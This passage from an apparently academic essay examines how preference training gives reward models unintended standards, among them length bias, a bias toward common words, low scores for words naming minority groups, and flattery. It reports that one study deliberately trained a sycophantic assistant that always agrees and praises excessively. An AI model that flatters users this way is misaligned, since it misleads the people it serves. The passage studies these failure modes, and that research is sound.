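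The choice of principles may be unstable too. Most people will agree that an AI should "be helpful" or "respect autonomy", but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests that this agreement may not reflect considered values. It also suggests that people might respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", two statements it treats as equivalent. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that the people a model serves should help write its principles and revise them over time, which raises the question of who has the authority to change them.

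### Length, flattery and other unintended standards

People choose the inputs to training but only partly determine the result. A reward model learns whatever helps it predict raters' choices, including patterns that neither the raters nor the developers meant to teach.

Length is a likely example. Bhatia and colleagues found that most pairs of chosen and rejected answers in two popular preference datasets differ in length, tone or writing style, and few differ much in the values they express. Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, perhaps because it looks more thorough. The reward model then learns to score the longer answer 0.41 higher. If the language model starts out equally likely to give either answer, training with β = 0.1 makes it give the longer one 98% of the time.

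Flattery can arise in the same way if raters like answers that agree with them. It can also come from example answers. Bhatia and colleagues connect Alpaca's supportive leaning to earlier findings that synthetic training data is often too agreeable. But supporting immigration isn't the same as flattering the user, so their 67% figure is only indirect evidence of flattery. Maiya and colleagues produced flattery deliberately, using a "sycophantic" constitution and ordinary training to make an assistant that always agrees and praises excessively.

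The evidence on length is also indirect, because a difference in length between two answers doesn't show that length affects a reward model's score. A researcher can test for this by padding an answer with repetition and checking whether the score rises. Adding a compliment to the user instead tests for an effect of flattery.

Researchers have observed other unintended standards more directly. In the 2025 study by Christian and colleagues, many reward models scored common words higher than rare ones, even after the analysis accounted for how positive the words were. Eight of the ten models did this for the question about the worst thing ever. The researchers suspect that this bias comes from pretraining, which trains a model to assign higher probabilities to common words.

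Some reward models gave very low scores to words for minority groups. The Llama-based model that preferred "freedom" ranked "homosexuals" among its lowest answers. Christian and colleagues think this is probably because such words often appear in the unsafe or rejected answers in preference data. Raters may have rejected those answers for being hateful, and the reward model may have learned to penalise mentions of the group instead.

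A reward model can also fail because a situation is new to it. When Kutasov and colleagues used scores from Anthropic's own preference model to select training examples, the result was even worse than the reduction to 15%. They believe that this model, like Claude, was poor at identifying appropriate behaviour in such situations.

### Does human origin make machine good uninformative?

If people supplied the text, examples, ratings and principles used in training, one could argue that what a model calls good is only a copy of their choices. Studying it would then teach us about those people and nothing about the model.

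The asthma case shows the flaw in this argument. Hospital staff's decisions had caused the pattern, but nobody wanted the model to follow it, and researchers had to examine the model to learn how large the effect was.

The reward models are a more direct counterexample, because two of them learned from identical preference pairs but ranked the same words differently. Nobody could have predicted both rankings from the pairs alone. People also chose the pretraining text, but that doesn't mean they chose what a model would learn from it. Similarly, people chose AlphaZero's rules and reward without writing down its standard of good play.

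The same human choices can also fit more than one notion of good. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes an attempt to infer a list of principles that would explain people's choices between answers. Lists produced with two different language models predicted new choices almost equally well (65.7% and 66.0%), but their content differed substantially. A model trained on such choices could have learned either list, or something else that fits the choices equally well.

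The argument is right that if a model's ratings match what its raters would have said, they mainly confirm that training worked, and we could have learned as much by reading the raters' guidelines. We learn more about the model from ratings that we would not have expected from its training data. Gemma's low rating of an answer that correctly disputed a question's premise might be an example, unless its raters also disliked being corrected.

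Having Gemma rate the same answers at several points in its training would help show where that low rating came from. If Gemma already rated corrections low before preference training, the raters can't have caused it. The comparison is harder with a purely pretrained model, which may not follow an instruction to give a rating. Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" to their questions to get such models to answer, but a similar change to the scoring prompt could affect the ratings.

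Even a clear result would show only which stage of training the rating depends on. None of these experiments traced how a model computes its scores. Christian and colleagues write that mechanistic interpretability will be needed to reveal exactly how reward models inherit values from pretraining.
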